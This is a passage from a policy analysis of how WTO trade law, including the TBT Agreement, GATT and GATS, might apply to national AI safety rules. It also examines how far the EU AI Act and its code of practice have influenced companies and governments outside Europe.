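Two governments could base conflicting AI rules on standards from different international bodies, and each could claim to have followed an international standard. By 2024 the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission had published 31 standards, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had published more than 100. Da Fonseca Azevedo cites a report in *The Economist* that China has tried to shift standard-setting towards the ITU, where it has more influence.

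Formal openness also doesn't guarantee that many countries take part. In September 2024 the joint committee had 40 participating members and 25 observers, but few came from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Companies in those regions may later have to comply with a standard that nobody from their country helped write.

### Sardines, cigarettes, tuna and seals

The European Communities, the EU's predecessor at the WTO, let only one species of fish, from European and nearby waters, be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru, which sold a related Pacific species, complained under Article 2.4. The UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius, had a voluntary standard that let sellers call such fish sardines if they added a description such as the country or species. In *EC–Sardines* (2002), the Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and this voluntary standard was the deciding fact.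 Peru had to show that the standard would work in Europe, and it succeeded partly because consumers in most European countries did not associate the word "sardines" with only one species. The following year Europe agreed to let Peru's fish be sold as sardines if the label included their scientific name.

The unfairness was more obvious in *US–Clove Cigarettes*. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that might attract young people, including fruit, chocolate and clove, but exempted menthol. Almost all the clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, and almost all the menthol ones were American. Indonesia argued that the ban was both discriminatory and unnecessary. The panel rejected the claim that it was unnecessary, so the United States was free to ban flavours for health reasons. But the Appellate Body found in 2012 that the menthol exemption broke Article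 2.1, because menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does. The United States argued that banning menthol might overwhelm clinics with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The judges were not convinced, since menthol smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes. The two countries settled in 2014, and the United States kept both the ban and the exemption.

In *US–Tuna II*, Mexico objected to the American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels. Mexican boats often caught tuna by chasing the dolphins that swam above them and surrounding both with a net. Tuna caught this way could not carry the label, even if an observer on board certified that no dolphins had died. The label was voluntary, but the Appellate Body still treated the rules as a technical regulation because sellers had no other lawful way to mention dolphins. It found discrimination because the United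 States was much less demanding about other fishing methods that also killed dolphins in other oceans.

Mexico also argued that the United States should have used the standard of an international dolphin conservation programme. The Appellate Body rejected this argument, drawing on the Six Principles. New countries could join the programme only by invitation, which would satisfy the principle of openness only if any country that asked to join was automatically invited.

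The United States responded to the discrimination ruling by tightening its rules for other fisheries rather than relaxing them for Mexico. It won in 2018, ten years after Mexico's complaint. A government that loses under Article 2.1 can therefore comply by becoming stricter with everyone.

*EC–Seal Products* showed that the TBT Agreement may not apply to a measure at all. Canada and Norway challenged the EU's 2009 ban on seal products, which had exceptions that included hunts by Inuit communities. The Appellate Body ruled in 2014 that the ban was not a technical regulation, because whether a sealskin could enter the EU depended on who had hunted the seal and why, not on any characteristic of the skin. The judges said that the agreement covers a production method only if it is sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. They declined to define that limit more exactly because the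 question raised "important systemic issues".

They then judged the ban under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. They accepted that the EU could act on Europeans' moral concerns about seal hunting, but found that it had applied the Inuit exception unfairly. Greenland's hunters benefited from it much more than Canada's. The EU changed the exceptions and kept the ban.

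The GATT gives a regulating government less room at the start of a case. Harm to imports can be enough for a breach, and the government must then defend its rule under one of the treaty's listed exceptions. *WTO Seal Products Case*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the Appellate Body's approach to the GATT has left little room for distinctions based on a rule's purpose. *WTO Trade and Environment Jurisprudence* (2017) similarly argues that the Appellate Body refuses to respect national regulatory distinctions, and calls the tuna ruling a sign of trouble to come. These criticisms have some legal force, but the outcomes were milder than they suggest. The clove ban, the dolphin label and the seal ban all survived in some form, and the 2017 article appeared before the United States won its last appeal in the tuna case. In these cases the WTO mostly objected to the rules' exceptions and uneven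 application.

### Palm oil and out-of-date data

The recent palm oil cases resemble a likely dispute about AI more closely, because the EU had to regulate a risk that it couldn't measure directly. If farmers sell existing crops as fuel, other farmers may clear forests to grow the missing food. Nobody can trace a litre of biodiesel to a particular felled tree. The EU decided that fuels with a high risk of causing this damage would gradually stop counting towards its renewable energy targets, and would not count at all by 2030. Only palm oil was classed as high-risk at the time. Companies could still sell palm-based fuel in Europe, but buyers would lose their main reason to choose it.

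Indonesia brought a case in December 2019 and Malaysia in January 2021, according to the European Commission (2024). The panels ruled on Malaysia's complaint in March 2024 and on Indonesia's in January 2025. In the Malaysian case, the panel treated both the phase-out and a separate 7% limit on crop-based fuels as technical regulations, according to its conclusions published by the WTO. It reasoned that the EU was in effect regulating the characteristics a biofuel needed to count as renewable energy. This reasoning makes the agreement's scope look somewhat wider than it did after the seal case.

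The panels looked for a reasonable basis for the EU's distinctions, not strict proof that European demand caused deforestation, and they found such a basis for the core of the policy. But the EU broke Article 2.1 by failing to review its data on time. The panel in the Indonesian case also found faults in how the EU had prepared, published and administered its measures.

Press reports disagreed on whether the EU or Indonesia had won the palm oil dispute. The Jakarta Post ran an AFP report under the headline *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025), while Palm Oil Magazine's *WTO Supports Indonesia* (2025) reported that the WTO had deemed the ban unfair. The EU (2025) told WTO members that the panel had found its legal framework compatible with trade rules "provided certain changes are made". That summary is fair, though it flatters the EU. Indonesia won on some points,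 but the panel left the EU free to treat palm oil differently from other fuels if the evidence supported it.

### An AI model without a safety evaluation

Suppose a country bans the sale of any general-purpose AI model unless a laboratory has tested, before release, whether the model can give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

Whether a safety rule for AI models is a technical regulation depends on its wording. A rule that a model must not give certain kinds of help sets a product characteristic, much as a required bursting pressure does for a physical product. A rule that someone must test the model, whatever the result, does not obviously set one. It is also hard to call that rule conformity assessment, because it gives the model no requirement to meet. A rule that only requires a test is easier to write while nobody agrees on what counts as a safe result, but it fits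 the TBT Agreement less well.

Rules about how developers build a model raise the question that the Appellate Body left open in the seal case. Removing dangerous material from the training data changes what the model can do, so a rule requiring this is closely connected to the product. The connection is doubtful for a requirement that the developer hold a licence or report how many chips it owns, because neither changes the model itself. Da Fonseca Azevedo raises the same doubt about the AI Act, because aims such as privacy and human rights may have little to do with a system's technical characteristics.

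If the agreement does apply, the country should have little trouble defending its aim. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021) describes rules on drones and 3D printers that governments had already sent to the TBT Committee. Some were meant to prevent misuse, such as printing weapons, rather than to make the machine safer. A heavy restriction is also easier to justify because the harm from a biological weapon would be grave.

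The country would still have to show that the test contributes to safety. An exporter could point out that evaluators often disagree and suggest checking models after release instead. A panel would probably reject that alternative for a model that anyone can download, since downloaded copies can't be recalled. A proposal to accept test results from a competent foreign laboratory would be much harder to reject.

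Exemptions could be harder to defend than the test. By Nagrath's count, only one European developer is above the computing threshold for the AI Act's heaviest duties. The EU can answer that models trained with more computing power tend to be more dangerous, which is a legitimate distinction as long as it remains true. If better algorithms allow smaller European models to do the same things, the exemption will start to look like the one for menthol cigarettes. The Commission can change the threshold, but the palm oil rulings suggest that a government can breach trade rules by failing to use such a power in time.

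The lack of an agreed standard weakens the legal position of both the importing country and an exporter challenging its rules. The importing country can't claim the protection of Article 2.5 if there is no standard to follow, and the exporter can't easily attack the country for ignoring one. The exporter might propose ISO/IEC 42001, but after *EC–Sardines* it would have to show that this standard could achieve the country's aim. That would be difficult, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model can do. The agreement also allows governments to cite "fundamental technological problems" as a reason not to use a standard, though no WTO ruling had interpreted that phrase when da Fonseca Azevedo wrote.

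Small changes to the imagined rule could change the result. The judgements in this table are predictions, since no panel has ruled on an AI safety measure.

| Change to the rule | Effect on foreign developers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts models already on sale, most of them domestic | They pay for tests that equally risky rivals avoid | Probably unlawful, unless the exemption is short and has a good reason |
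| Accepts only laboratories inside the country | They may have to repeat a test they have already passed | Doubtful if foreign laboratories are equally reliable |
| Requires a full new test after every update | They face constant delays, as do domestic developers | Doubtful for updates that can't affect the danger |
| Requires every developer to hand over its source code | They risk losing trade secrets | Doubtful if testing the finished model would be enough |
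| Applies the same reliable test to everyone | They pay the same fee as domestic developers | Probably lawful, even if some can't afford it |

### Is a chatbot a good?

The TBT Agreement covers goods but not services. A hospital scanner that contains an AI model is a good. A chatbot that runs in an American data centre and answers questions from France looks much more like a service. A model that a French company downloads and runs on its own computers could be either.

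Da Fonseca Azevedo infers from WTO members' notifications that they are not really assessing whether AI is a good or a service. The form for notifying a new rule has a field for the products it covers, but the usual customs codes have no general entry for information technology. The EU notified its AI Act under a code from ISO's system for classifying standards, while Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. A notification doesn't bind a panel, so a panel could decide years later that the agreement never applied.

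If the rule concerns a service, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its most important duties depend on what each country has promised, so a country that has promised to open a sector can't limit foreign suppliers as freely as one that hasn't. Antigua's case against American restrictions on internet gambling is a precedent for cutting off a service supplied online from abroad. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero, which the United States had promised not to impose. It accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the United States lost in part because American companies seemed to be allowed to take online bets on horse races. Under this treaty too, an exception for home firms undermined a defence that might otherwise have succeeded.

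### Banning AI from uncertified countries

In an appendix to their plan for an International AI Organization, Trager and colleagues argue that states could lawfully refuse AI from countries without certified oversight. The GATT and the GATS allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade. The TBT Agreement treats safety and national security as legitimate aims and relies heavily on international standards, which the new organisation could write.

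Trager and colleagues accept that the bans might have to pass a "necessity test" that the WTO developed in earlier disputes. The test depends on how important the interest at stake is, how much the measure helps protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They think the danger from AI would easily satisfy the first condition. They say that how much the bans would contribute, and whether there are milder alternatives, depends on how the bans are designed, but conclude that the bans would probably pass "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI".

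Much of the argument depends on that condition, because a ban contributes little to safety if customs officers can't trace the AI in a product. Trager and colleagues also assume that trade law applies to AI. In a footnote, they call this assumption debatable and support it partly with a dispute over China's rules for foreign publications and recordings. The Appellate Body held in that dispute that a promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet.

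If the organisation began as a small club, its standards might not count as international. The dolphin programme failed for this reason, and a club that chose which countries to invite would face the same objection, however good its standards were.

A dispute about shrimp is the closest precedent for the ban itself. The United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States pursued it. American officials had demanded that exporting countries adopt essentially the same programme that applied in the United States, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They had also refused shrimp caught with the right turtle-saving device if the boat's country was not certified. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and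 tried to negotiate a wider agreement. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001.

Certifying countries therefore looks possible but risky. States that wanted to ban uncertified AI would need to negotiate with the excluded countries and accept different systems of oversight. They would find it hardest to defend their treatment of individual developers. A well-tested model from a country without a regulator is like shrimp caught with a turtle-saving device in an uncertified country. The banning states could reply that an inspector can see the device on a net, whereas a test of an AI model is unreliable unless a trustworthy government backs it. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be weaker if an independent laboratory in a certified country had tested the model.

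States could also invoke national security. The GATT permits a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and Trager and colleagues emphasise those words. The United States has long held that they leave the decision entirely to the government concerned, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether the circumstances listed in the treaty existed, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. A wave of AI-assisted attacks from a hostile state might count as an emergency, but a general worry that foreign models are badly tested probably wouldn't. The TBT Agreement has no equivalent clause, so lawyers would also have to argue over whether the GATT's exception can excuse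 a breach of it.

### Rulings without an appeal court

The United States appealed against the steel rulings, but the Appellate Body could not hear the appeal. It has had too few members to take a case since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing "into the void".

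Da Fonseca Azevedo goes slightly too far in describing the dispute system as not functioning. Panels still work, and the palm oil cases ended without an appeal. The EU, China and some other members have also agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint about the AI Act could reach a final ruling. The United States has not joined that arrangement, so the loser of a dispute between it and the EU could leave the case unresolved by appealing.

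Even a working trade dispute system would be slow for AI. Indonesia waited more than five years for its panel report, and Mexico's tuna case took ten years. A ruling on a safety test could arrive after the affected models had left the market.

### Complaints in committee

Most disagreements never reach a WTO panel. A government must notify the WTO of a draft technical regulation if it could significantly affect trade and doesn't follow a relevant international standard. Other members can comment while the draft is still easy to change. If they still object, they can raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee. By July 2024 members had submitted 54,643 notifications and raised 835 concerns, but the WTO counted only 11 disputes. Discussion probably resolved many of the problems, though some governments may have given up because a formal dispute seemed too slow or expensive.

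Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that about 500 of the notifications concerned digital products, including connected devices, drones, self-driving cars and medical software, and that these led to 51 trade concerns. The figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search and manual sorting. The United States, Brazil, the EU and China were among the most active notifiers.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, listing its aims as consumer protection, health or safety, quality requirements and harmonisation. China raised a trade concern in March 2022, saying that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asking the EU to drop a requirement that gave regulators access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's and had to be broad enough to cover future technology. It said regulators would get source code only after a reasoned request, when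 they needed it to check a high-risk system. From November 2022 China also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that the fines were modelled on existing laws such as the GDPR.

EU lawmakers did narrow the definition before passing the Act, and they allowed access to source code only when other ways of checking a system have proved insufficient. The available evidence doesn't justify giving China much credit for these changes, because companies and EU governments had been pressing for similar ones.

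Da Fonseca Azevedo finds the TBT Committee's discussions of AI rather superficial. Members raise important questions but seldom propose technical solutions. They often settle matters in private, so other exporters can't tell what one country conceded to another or whether they could ask for the same. The committee could copy the more structured procedure of the WTO's food safety committee, which has a facilitator, deadlines and a report on the outcome.

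The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) reports that the committee discussed 79 trade concerns at that meeting in November 2026. Members reported progress on three earlier concerns, including one about an Indonesian law on halal products. At a session on data standards, speakers warned that incompatible rules raise costs for exporters, especially small businesses in developing countries.

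Pressure from outside the committee sometimes matters more than the discussion inside it. In 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold there would have to use its own encryption standard, WAPI, instead of ordinary Wi-Fi security. China said it wanted better security, and early Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break. But the government kept the encryption method secret and gave it only to about two dozen Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor, and show it technical details of its products.

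The United States had a plausible case under the TBT Agreement, because an international standard for wireless networks already existed and access to the encryption method clearly favoured Chinese firms. It didn't bring the case. Instead, senior American officials wrote to the Chinese government in March 2004, and Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China when the rule took effect. In April China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China later asked ISO to adopt WAPI as an international standard, but ISO's members voted it down in 2006 and chose a rival from IEEE.

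Diplomacy ended the dispute within months, faster than any panel could have. It worked because China wanted Intel's chips and good relations with Washington. A small country with the same complaint would have had much less leverage. The settlement also left no ruling on when a government may insist on its own digital security technology. Such a ruling would be useful now that several governments are writing rules for AI.

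### A costly rule that applies to everyone

Trade law works best against a rule that treats equally risky products differently and favours home firms. The exemption for menthol cigarettes is the clearest example, and WAPI would probably have been another. A panel can compare the products, look at who makes them and ask the government to explain the difference.

Trade law is much less effective against a rule that is merely expensive than against one that discriminates. Complainants in the clove, tuna and palm oil cases argued that a measure restricted trade more than necessary, and none of these claims succeeded in the end. A complainant has to find a less restrictive alternative that protects people just as well, and the regulating government chooses the level of protection. If the cost of a reliable safety test drove a small foreign company out of the market, the company's government would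 have a weak case as long as small domestic companies had to pay for the test too.

Governments that want to protect home firms can model a safety test on their own companies' procedures and apply it to everyone. Unless an exporter can show that a different test would work as well, a trade panel may conclude that the test is only a strict rule that foreign firms find harder to meet. Conversely, a government that acts in good faith can lose a case because it grants a badly designed exemption or updates its data late.

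Winning a WTO case also does little for companies that a bad rule has already harmed. The WTO normally tells the losing government to change its measure and does not award compensation for sales already lost. If the government refuses, the winner may raise tariffs on goods from the losing country, but this threat is more useful to a large importer such as the United States than to a small one such as Guatemala.

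Each case also concerns one government's measures. Suppose three countries require different safety tests, all reasonable and open to foreign developers on equal terms. A panel could find all three tests lawful, but a developer selling in all three countries would still have to pass each one. The duty to accept foreign results "whenever possible" might help if the tests measured the same thing. Otherwise the countries would have to agree on a common test, which the TBT Agreement encourages but doesn't require.

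## How far EU AI rules have reached beyond the EU

Governments that can't agree on a common AI test may still end up with one if companies apply the EU's rules everywhere or other states copy them. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, so there is now some evidence on whether either is happening. Most of it concerns what companies and governments have written down rather than what they have changed.

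### About 96 companies

The most widely reported figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charity. The Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* describes the data, which cover nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors and come from a voluntary reporting framework that it built with UNESCO. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, and that the Foundation regards this as evidence of a Brussels Effect. But the 47% applies only to a subset reached by narrowing the sample in several steps, the first of which excludes most of the companies.

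| Group | Share of the previous group | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the analysis | | 2,973 |
| Those with a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Those that also refer to the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Those that also have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

About 96 foreign companies, or 3% of the sample, therefore cite the Act. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 91 to 102. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

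The 47% also depends on how many foreign companies are in the sample. If 2,400 of the 2,973 companies had headquarters outside the EU, about 4% of the foreign companies would cite the Act, compared with 19% of the EU companies. The 47% would then mostly reflect the larger number of foreign companies in the sample.

About 34 of the 96 companies (35%) are American, and slightly more than half of those are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the data cites the Act, the highest rate of any sector in the country. British, Swiss and Norwegian companies are also well represented. One would expect this pattern if companies cited the Act because they have European customers, but big technology companies may also cite it more because they have more lawyers and publish longer disclosures than most.

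A company can mention a law without adopting its standards. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* describes American companies that list the Act as a risk in their reports to investors. The consulting firm Gartner warned that complying "may impose significant costs on our business". A reference to the Act in a company's governance framework is stronger evidence that it has adopted the Act's standards, but doesn't show that it has changed a product.

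### When the Act binds a foreign company

Hajdari's article begins by saying that the foreign companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But being headquartered outside the EU does not by itself exempt them, as the article later explains.

Okoro and Radeljić (2026) give two examples of the Act's reach in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*. If a company in Lagos calculates credit scores and a European lender relies on them, the Act may apply to the company even though its software runs in Nigeria. If an African bank uses a fraud-detection tool only on its own customers, the Act probably doesn't apply. A company can also take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on someone else's system or substantially modifying it.

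The Act can still affect companies outside its legal scope. A European customer may add audit clauses to a contract because it needs the supplier's records to meet its own duties. Or it may simply prefer suppliers that can show how they test their systems. Okoro and Radeljić treat these as separate kinds of exposure, because a contract clause doesn't make the supplier subject to the whole Act.

The Act leaves most AI systems largely unregulated, so Passador (2025) overstates its reach in writing that any AI system that touches the EU market triggers obligations. That claim is still closer to the truth than the idea that American companies can ignore the Act.

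What a citation shows depends on whether the company has a legal duty to comply. Suppose an American company sells hiring software in Paris and Dallas. If it tests only the Paris version for bias, because European law will require that, the Act has affected an American company but hasn't helped job applicants in Texas. The Brussels Effect, in Bradford's sense, begins when the company tests the Dallas version too. The Foundation's published figures don't separate these cases.

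### Written policies and individual decisions

Companies that mention the Act tend to have a clear AI strategy, board oversight and some openness about the data they use. According to Hajdari, the foreign companies among them do better on these points than the European ones. The Act may not be the reason, since a foreign company that cites a European law is probably unusually careful or unusually good at writing policies.

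Training is an exception. More European companies offer staff retraining or courses on AI (49.4%) than foreign companies do (40.6%). Staff knowledge of AI was among the first things the Act regulated, with a duty that began in February 2025. Binding law may have achieved something here that voluntary alignment did not, though European companies might have trained their staff more even without it.

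A much smaller share of companies worldwide, 12.4%, has a policy that requires a person to review particular AI decisions, and nearly half of those companies haven't worked out how to do it in practice. The 12.4% covers the whole sample, so it can't be used to compare companies that cite the Act with those that don't. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

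This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that documentation would spread more easily than human oversight. It could also be symbolic adoption. But many companies may simply not have started assessing effects on rights, because the legal duty to do so hasn't begun.

### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign.

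In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the remaining duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't on the list.

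Most of the leading American developers have accepted a European document, the EU code of practice, as a description of how they should manage dangerous models. That is considerable influence for a market with few frontier developers of its own. But the code was voluntary only in a limited sense, because the underlying duties bind every developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not it signs. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. For many of them, signing was probably the cheapest way to comply in Europe.

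It is also unclear how much the safety chapter changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a frontier safety framework before the code existed, so the Commission may partly have written down what these companies already said they did. Better evidence of European influence would be a safeguard that a developer added because of the code and then kept for users outside the EU.

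Despite Meta's refusal, the European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate code on marking AI-generated content, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Marking is a good candidate for worldwide use because developers can't know in advance where an image will appear. An image generated in Texas can be on a French website an hour later, so marking every image may be simpler than guessing which ones will reach Europe.

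Even inside the EU, developers have complied unevenly with the less convenient duties. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported around the start of 2026 that leading commercial developers had described their training data only broadly, though the Act requires them to disclose its sources. Open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published more detail. The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

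The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. In an open letter, they point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. If this scrutiny led a developer to improve its security, users everywhere would probably benefit, because they all use the same model.

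### One model with two sets of documents

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes two opposing arguments about whether developers will keep a single version for all markets. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to split by market than data protection rules were. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and then had little reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full risk assessments only to Europeans. Preparing two sets of documents costs little compared with training a model.

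Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. Adapting a model to each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models whose developers may have to change them to reduce their risks. The code's transparency chapter mostly concerns documents, which a developer can vary by country, while its safety chapter is more likely to affect the model itself. But a developer could still run the same tests for everyone and add some of the resulting safeguards only in Europe.

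Developers do vary their privacy policies. OpenAI, for example, had a separate one for Europe, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 74 versions of the policies of model developers in five countries, along with 115 related documents. Tao, Pan and colleagues compared successive versions sentence by sentence and matched the 3,463 edits they found to a timeline of events. Product releases and regulatory action were the main reasons for changes, though regulators' influence was often delayed.

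This suggests that regulators can change what developers publish, but it is weak evidence about the AI Act. The data end in August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and privacy policies mainly concern personal data, which the GDPR covers. Developers also sometimes replaced the names of laws with broader phrases, so a law could influence a policy without being named in it.

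Some companies have instead released products late in Europe or withheld them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple announced in 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in Europe, and they reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model, released in September 2024, gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

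These cases show that companies will temporarily withhold products from Europe, but the AI Act wasn't the main reason in most of them. Google's delay concerned data protection, Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and Meta complained of unpredictable regulation in general. All three decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. A late release also differs from a separate European product, since Europeans may eventually get the same model as everyone else.

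A new European ban will be a better test of the Brussels Effect. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that can predictably be made to produce such material, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Lawmakers suggest precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The first two change the model and would probably protect people in every country, but a provider could switch on a filter only for European users.

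### What other governments have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions they call "AI middle-powers". These include the EU, and none has a frontier AI developer. The study recorded which of four kinds of provision on general-purpose AI each jurisdiction had or lacked: assessment of serious risks, model testing, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents.

By the end of July 2026, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as strategies and official guidance. About three quarters of the binding documents didn't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

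Most binding duties fall on companies that use AI or sell products built on it. Banks and online platforms already have regulators, so governments have made those regulators responsible for AI too. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what someone does with a system as what the system can do. A ban on AI-assisted fraud lets a government punish the fraudster afterwards, but it doesn't require the developer to check whether a new model makes fraud easier.

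These results give mixed support to the view that trade spreads higher standards. The AI Act made "general-purpose AI" a legal category, and many governments now discuss the same four topics as the EU. But duties on developers that an authority can enforce, which are the costly part, have barely spread within this group. The pattern is closer to Crum's account, in which governments share broad goals but try their own methods. The shared topics also don't prove that governments copied the EU, since many of them take part in the same international discussions.

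The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. California has written its own law for the developers the EU most wants to influence. The law, SB 53, covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that SB 53 is built around "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

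### Few close copies

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that the EU AI Act has inspired few copies. It cites two laws in Peru and drafts in Canada and Brazil, though even this short list needs some qualification.

Peru passed its first AI law in July 2023, when the EU's was still a draft. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which sorted AI by risk as the EU's law does, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, and Schwab and colleagues describe the country as still legislating in 2026. Greenleaf also lists Chile's legislature among those that have followed the EU's Act to a significant extent.

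South Korea has gone further than most countries in adopting rules like the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. It also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. But it has no list of banned practices like the EU's, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while EU fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. The Korean government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer therefore has much less to lose by ignoring the Korean law than the EU one.

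More countries may copy the EU's rules. CEPA suggests that a scandal, such as a death caused by an autonomous vehicle, could lead politicians to turn to the European model because it is ready to use. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in their sample. But drafts often change, and some never become law, as happened in Canada.

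### Exporting product safety law

Governments that copy the EU's AI Act may also copy its weaknesses. In *Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) point out that the Act follows the EU's product safety laws, under which a manufacturer checks a product against certain requirements before selling it. They argue that this approach gives only limited protection to some of the values the EU wants to promote, including fundamental rights.

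A country that adopted only the technical requirements of the EU AI Act would protect people less than the EU does. A facial recognition system could be accurate, resist hacking and come with good instructions, and a government could still use it to find everyone who attended a protest. Better testing of the software wouldn't prevent that harm, because it comes from the government's decision. The EU also bans some uses of AI outright, and Europeans have data protection authorities and courts that can enforce their rights.

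Almada and Radu think the EU has made this worse by trying to shape other agreements along the same lines, including the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, so its treaty might otherwise have offered a different approach. The treaty's reach is also uneven, since none of the eleven states from outside the organisation that helped to negotiate it was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

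This is a strong criticism of the Act as a way to protect rights, but it applies less to the most dangerous models. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends largely on the model, so testing it before release makes sense. Product rules are also the easiest for trade to spread abroad. In a later chapter, *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) concludes that the EU's approach is neither unavoidable nor a gold standard, though other countries can still learn from it.

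### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards explaining in detail how companies could meet the high-risk requirements, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Foreign companies that want to follow the EU's lead can therefore adopt one more management standard, but they still lack most of the technical detail.

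The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of those duties would have begun. It gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
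| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Some accounts still give the old dates. Hajdari writes that from August 2026 companies using high-risk AI must assess its effects on rights, and Okoro and Radeljić also use the earlier timetable. Uuk says the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 and reports that the Commission is still collecting comments on a template for the assessments.

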